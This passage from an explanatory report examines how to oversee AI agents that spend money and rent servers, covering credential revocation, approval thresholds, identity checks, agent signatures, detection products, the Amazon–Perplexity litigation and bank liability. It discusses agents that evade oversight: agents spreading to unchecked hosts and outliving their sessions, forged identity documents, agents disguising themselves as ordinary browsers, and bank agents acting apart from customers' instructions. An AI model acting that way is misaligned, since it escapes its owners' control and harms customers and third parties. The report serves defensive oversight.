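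Logs help mainly after the event, and alerts only if somebody can act on them. Closing the chat may leave an agent's credentials working, so to stop the agent the user also has to delete its access tokens and end its signed-in sessions. According to Notebookcheck, the user ends a session in ChatGPT's cloud browser by clearing the site's data in ChatGPT's settings, and can't do it from the website itself.

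Servers that the agent started keep running, and adding to the bill, after the agent stops. If the agent installed a second agent on one of them, with its own copy of a wallet key or token, the second agent can keep working too. The user should therefore list everything the first agent created and cancel every credential it had. Once the first agent loses its access, it can't help with the clean-up.

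Emptying the wallet prevents further losses but doesn't recover stablecoin that the agent has already sent. Cloudflare has proposed a version of x402 that settles payments later, partly to allow time for disputes. This would give the account holder a chance to stop a payment, but the seller would have to wait for its money and might not get it.

### Which actions need a person

Asking for approval is worthwhile when it prevents more loss than it costs in time. Suppose a request takes t dollars' worth of the user's time, the agent is wrong with probability p, and the user catches an error with probability c. If the whole payment would be lost, asking pays for itself above

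L = t/(pc)

Thirty seconds of the user's time is worth 25 cents at $30 an hour. If the agent is wrong once in 100 purchases and the user catches errors as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, L is about $184. If a clearer request raised the user's chance of catching an error to 50 percent, L would fall to $50. With either threshold, it is worth asking about a $500 transfer but not about a three-cent payment for data.

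This calculation works for purchases, where the loss has a price. For other actions, the user has to consider how easily somebody could reverse them and who else they might affect, as OpenAI did with Operator. For the server job, a reasonable arrangement might look like this:

| Action | Can the user undo it? | Who could lose? | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing prices | Nothing to undo | Hardly anyone | A log |
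| Paying three cents for data | Usually not | The user, slightly | A spending cap |
| Renting the server | Yes, apart from the rent so far | The user | A cap and a list of sellers |
| Changing the live website | Often, with a backup | The user and visitors | A test account first, then a person's approval |
| Destroying a server | Not without a backup | The user and perhaps customers | A separate credential and a person's approval |
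| Emailing customers | No | The user and customers | A person reads the message |

Some users already make similar distinctions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four coding sessions at once and checks on them only when he needs to. When Claude reviews other people's code for him, he goes back to approving its actions and reads each review before it goes out. A bad review wastes a colleague's time, while a mistake in his own code mostly affects him.

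An account holder can choose to risk $50 of their own money but can't accept a risk on someone else's behalf. A spending limit based on what the account holder can afford to lose may therefore be far too high for an agent that sends messages, publishes software or runs servers that can reach other people's systems.

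## Oversight by outsiders: identity checks, agent identification and liability

A user can limit an agent by giving it a small budget and an access token with narrow permissions, but some users are careless, and some agents have no known owner. Companies can still refuse to serve such an agent, and a court can decide who pays for any damage it causes. However, they often see only a login, a wallet address or a series of clicks. In the autumn of 2026, several large American banks and retailers responded by blocking agents or making customers responsible for whatever their agents do.

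### Identity checks at banks, exchanges and cloud companies

American law requires banks to verify the identity of customers who open accounts, and it places similar duties on cryptocurrency exchanges, which convert dollars into coins and back. Cloud companies often rely on identity checks that others have made, as DigitalOcean does with cards and Cloudflare does with Stripe accounts.

| Company | What it typically checks | Main gap |
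|---|---|---|
| Card issuer (US) | Name, address, date of birth and an identification number | Somebody else may use the card details |
| Exchange (US) | Much the same | The customer can move the coins to a wallet that nobody has checked |
| Cloud company | Often a payment method and an email address | A free plan or a stablecoin payment provides weaker evidence |

The best argument for stricter identity checks at cloud companies is that they make it harder for unsupervised agents to spread. An agent that spreads to ten hosts needs ten accounts, and if every host asks for a passport, it needs a willing person or a convincing forgery each time. A host that finds one abandoned agent can also look for other servers registered under the same name and shut them all down.

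But the agent needs only one host that doesn't check. If a share c of hosts check properly and the agent tries k of them at random, its chance of finding one that doesn't is

P = 1 − cᵏ

If 90 percent of hosts check customers' identities and an agent tries 20 hosts, it has about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one that doesn't check. The agent might not even have to search, because Conway sells servers without asking for a name and advertises to agents looking for such a host.

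Forgery is also a growing problem, because better image generators could help agents pass the kind of identity check that every model failed in RepliBench. Checking a document number against the issuing government's records is harder to defeat with a forged image, but a host may not have access to those records.

The checks also burden people who have done nothing wrong. A host that collects passports has to store them safely, and a journalist may have a good reason to rent a server without leaving a name. Some customers have no passport or bank account, or have documents that a foreign company doesn't recognise. A host could reduce this burden by checking only customers who rent large machines. That would spare customers who rent a $6 server, but it would miss an agent like OpenClaw, which can run on one.

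Even a perfect identity check identifies only the person who opened the account. The user in the server example could pass it easily, then hand the account to an agent and forget about it.

### How an agent can identify itself

A browser normally sends each website a short piece of text, called a user-agent string, that identifies the browser. An agent could identify itself the same way, but any program can send any string, including Google Chrome's.

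A signature is harder to fake. Help Net Security's *Fingerprint enables enterprises to tell trusted AI agents apart from bots* (2026) describes Web Bot Auth, a method that Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare created and that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, is considering. The company that provides the agent publishes a public key and keeps the matching private key. Its software then signs each request the agent sends. In simplified form, the signature is

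σ = Sign(website, time, expiry)

The website looks up the public key and uses it to check the signature σ, much as a blockchain checks a payment. The signature covers the website's address and an expiry time, so someone who copies it can't use it on another site or after it expires.

Fingerprint's *Detect AI Agents with 100% Accuracy* claims to identify with certainty agents whose providers sign their requests in this way. The claim is plausible for signed requests, but the method provides no information about agents that don't sign. A valid OpenAI signature shows that the request came from OpenAI's service, but not which of its many customers was using it.

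Cloudflare's planned cloudflare.pay would connect an agent to its owner through a name such as research.example.cloudflare.pay. According to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare gives AI agents wallets with built-in spending controls*, each name would map to a pair of cryptographic keys, much as the web's naming system maps a site's name to a numerical address. Verdict reports that the system is optional and that businesses may refuse agents that don't use it or give priority to those that do.

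The name is only as informative as the account behind it, which may be a free one with only an email address. Socure, an identity-checking company, plans a credential that links an agent to a person or business Socure has already verified. According to Help Net Security's *Socure links AI agents to verified people and businesses* (2026), any site could check this credential without contacting Socure, and an agent could pass proof of its authority to another agent when handing over work. Socure expects to release the credential in the first half of 2027.

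### Detecting agents that stay silent

Many agents don't sign their requests. Maynard, in *Silent Agents Are Already on Your Site*, names two personal assistants, Meta's Muse and a start-up's Instinct, that work through ordinary browser sessions without identifying themselves. Maynard works for Akamai, which sells software for managing such traffic. OpenAI's assistant, Dots, signs its requests when it uses OpenAI's cloud browser. If a website blocks that browser, OpenAI suggests that customers try using Dots on their own computer, where it doesn't sign its requests.

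Fingerprint's *How to Detect Instinct’s AI Agent* explains that when a site sends the user a login code, Instinct texts the user to ask for the code and then enters it. The site has then confirmed that the customer is involved, but it has logged in the agent.

The same page describes an investor who asked Instinct to get a table at a popular New York restaurant. Instinct contacted the booking service Resy "hundreds of times every hour of the day", and Resy deactivated the investor's account but later restored it. The investor did want the table, so checking his identity would not have prevented the repeated requests.

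Plaid, an American company that connects bank accounts to other apps, released Agent Detection in November 2026. According to The Paypers' *Plaid launches Agent Detection for AI agents*, the product uses thousands of signals from the device, the network and the visitor's behaviour to judge whether the visitor is a person or an agent, and it identifies the agent's provider. Plaid claims that it found 2.3 times as many agent sessions as competing products without raising more false alarms. We can't tell from this how many sessions it missed, because that depends on how many the competitors found. If a competitor found 20 of every 100 agent sessions, Plaid would have found 46, but if it found 40, Plaid would have found 92.

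Oscilar, which sells a rival agent-detection product, counted 198,538 agent sessions on financial and business platforms between September 1 and October 22, 2026. Help Net Security's *Oscilar Agentic Intelligence brings AI agent detection to real-time risk decisions* (2026) reports that 13 percent reached a payment page and 15 percent carried no identifying header or signature. The true share of unidentified sessions is probably higher, because a detector is most likely to miss these. If Oscilar caught every identified session but only half of the unidentified ones, the share would be about 26 percent.

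A person and an agent may also take turns controlling a session. Oscilar found that control passed between them in roughly one in nine of the interactive sessions it could classify. A bank that checks only at login may therefore be wrong about who is in control at the time of a payment.

### Ownership is not permission

If an agent asks for ten large servers, DigitalOcean can tell from a signature which customer to bill, but not that the customer wanted only one small server.

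| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed-in session | Somebody logged in to this account | Whether a person or an agent is acting |
| Plaid's Agent Detection | An agent is probably acting, and whose product it is | What the customer told it to do |
| Web Bot Auth signature | Which provider's service sent the request | Which user it serves, and what that user allowed |
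| cloudflare.pay name | Which Cloudflare account owns the agent | What the owner allowed |
| Signed mandate | What the user agreed to let the agent buy | Whether the user would want this particular purchase |

Biometric Update's *Socure launches Agent Intelligence to verify who’s behind AI agents* repeats an Axios report that banks have found agents in customers' accounts taking actions that seemed independent of the customers' instructions. One executive said the industry has trouble telling an authorised agent from one that has gone rogue.

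Socure's scoring system gives a business separate scores for an agent's identity, authorisation and risk. Plaid plans a channel through which customers could approve specific actions, which would give a bank better evidence than a detector can. Plaid currently gives AI assistants read-only access, so they can look at a balance but can't move money.

### Whether a website may refuse a user's agent

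In the United States, the main case on this question is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser. Comet's agent, the Assistant, can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon alleged that Comet falsely identified itself as Google Chrome. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, and a similar California law.

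On March 9, 2026, a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept Comet's agent out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the injunction on August 4. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* calls the decision the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents may use online platforms for their users.

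The decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Judge Milan Smith (2026) explains in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* that Comet runs on the user's machine. The browser requests a page from Amazon, and the Assistant sends screenshots of it to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions. On the facts before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The CFAA applies to a person who gains access, and the court considered the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user had therefore accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

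Amazon relied on an earlier Ninth Circuit case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power had its users' permission to act on Facebook, but the court held it liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop. Amazon had also told Perplexity to stop. Smith replied that the court in *Power Ventures* had assumed there was access without discussing it. The distinction is fairly narrow, and Smith acknowledged that no earlier case was a perfect match. He also relied on the rule that courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour, and worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

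The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims on the facts presented, so the ruling doesn't give agents a right to enter websites. The court left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. On September 10, the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

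Ten days later, Amazon began blocking Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent had violated the conditions they had accepted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also filed an amended complaint, which accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something its own servers contradicted. The accusation could be important because the August ruling relied on an account of which computers contacted Amazon.

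In the latest ruling, around December 1, a federal judge in California removed parts of Amazon's amended lawsuit against Perplexity but allowed claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, which Amazon still has to prove (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

It isn't clear how the August reasoning would apply to Instinct, which runs a browser on a remote computer, so the website receives requests from the agent company's machine, not the user's. The Ninth Circuit expressly didn't decide whether a company could gain access by exercising more control over its agent.

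The wider argument is whether an agent is more like a customer's browser or another business. Amazon compares Muse to a food delivery app, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon also says Muse appears to store customers' passwords, while Meta says Muse can use them without seeing them. Perplexity argues that people should be free to choose their own AI, and that Amazon's real objection is that agents don't look at advertisements. The appeals court was sympathetic to Perplexity's argument about choice.

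Publishers have the same interest in advertising and say so openly. In Press Gazette's *US publishers back Amazon in AI agent access dispute with Perplexity*, a trade group argues that advertisers pay for human readers, so a news site that can't tell agents from subscribers will find its advertising harder to sell. This costs the site money, but it doesn't show that the user has done anything wrong.

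A website could also act against the user. Amazon at first suspended the accounts of some customers who used Comet, then reversed course, according to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. The article, written before the August ruling, argues that acting against the user may be the more appropriate remedy, since a person who appoints an agent is generally responsible for what it does. That principle developed for human agents, and few shops will want to penalize good customers because of the browser they use.

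Maynard recommends setting rules for each action instead of banning agents or admitting them everywhere. A cloud company could let any agent read its price list, require a signature before renting it a server, and ask the account holder to confirm a deletion.

### Banks shift the risk to customers

The banks acted within a few weeks of Muse's launch. JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said publicly in October 2026 that they don't let outside agents log in as customers, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. Schwab's chief executive said the company blocks unauthorised agents from moving clients' money 10 to 20 times a week. Wells Fargo didn't announce a block, but under terms that took effect on November 24, customers use agents at their own risk and the bank treats every transaction an agent starts as authorised.

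Banks have a good security reason to be cautious, because an agent that uses the customer's password leaves no separate record. But banks could also lose money if agents move customers' savings to accounts that pay more interest. Moving $10,000 from an account paying 0.1 percent to one paying 3.3 percent would earn the customer $330 a year instead of $10. One estimate put the possible cost to banks at $47 billion a year.

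In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, issued a rule requiring banks to share account data with third parties that a customer authorises. The rule might have settled how agents get access to this data, but a court blocked its enforcement. The bureau is now reconsidering the rule, including whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a customer's representative.

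JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, described the effect of using an agent as "a liability transfer", according to More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*. Citi's new terms are especially strict. Customers bear the loss even if the AI tool leaks their login details or somebody hacks it, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish article. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that customers take on no extra liability when they use Citi's own AI tools.

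### Who bears the loss

A bank's terms can't override federal law, as Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) points out. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits what customers lose through unauthorised electronic transfers from personal accounts, often to $50 if they promptly report a stolen card or password. Customers can't sign away the rights the Act gives them.

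However, the rules under the Act generally don't treat a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave the card or password to the person who made it, unless the customer has told the bank that the person no longer has permission. How this applies to an AI agent is arguable. If a court treated the agent as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did under the hacking law, the customer would have made the transfer. If it treated the agent as a person to whom the customer had given a password, the customer would probably still bear the loss. Either way, the banks have a strong case when an agent makes a mistake. Citi's position is weaker when a thief steals the password from an AI company, because the customer never gave the thief permission.

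The table shows the likely result for a consumer in the United States. The first column of outcomes is the least settled.

| Payment | The agent misreads the request | A thief uses stolen details | The seller doesn't deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | The user, unless the seller gives a refund | The card issuer, above $50 | The user can dispute the charge |
| Bank transfer | The user | Usually the bank, if the user reports it in time | The user has to pursue the seller |
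| Stablecoin from the user's own wallet | The user | Usually the user | The user has to pursue the seller |

The method of payment matters less than one might expect when an agent misreads a request. A cardholder who asked for a server in New York and got one in Frankfurt has received what the agent ordered, so the seller probably doesn't have to give a refund, though it may do so to keep the customer. Sellers are changing their terms to make this clearer. The American retailer Target, for example, now classifies purchases through an agent as authorised by the customer.

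Withdrawing an agent's permission can be difficult. Wells Fargo requires customers to revoke an agent's authority in time, keep proof that they did so and show it on request. The bank says customers can revoke that authority outside its systems, where it may not see the change. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asks what happens if a customer can prove they told the agent to stop but it continued anyway. The safest course is to also change the password and notify the bank.

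The user might try to recover the money from the agent's developer, for example by arguing that the product was defective. Smith wrote that there was little or no case law on who is responsible for the actions of AI agents, and he left open whether such claims could succeed. Contracts may make these claims harder to win, since companies can write terms like Stripe's that leave the user responsible.

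All these rules depend on finding somebody to hold responsible. If an agent pays for its own server from an anonymous wallet and runs a scam, the victim has no account holder to sue. An exchange's records might identify the person who first put money in the wallet. If they don't, a court could still order the host to switch off the server or Circle to freeze the wallet's USDC, but the victim would recover money only if some was left.
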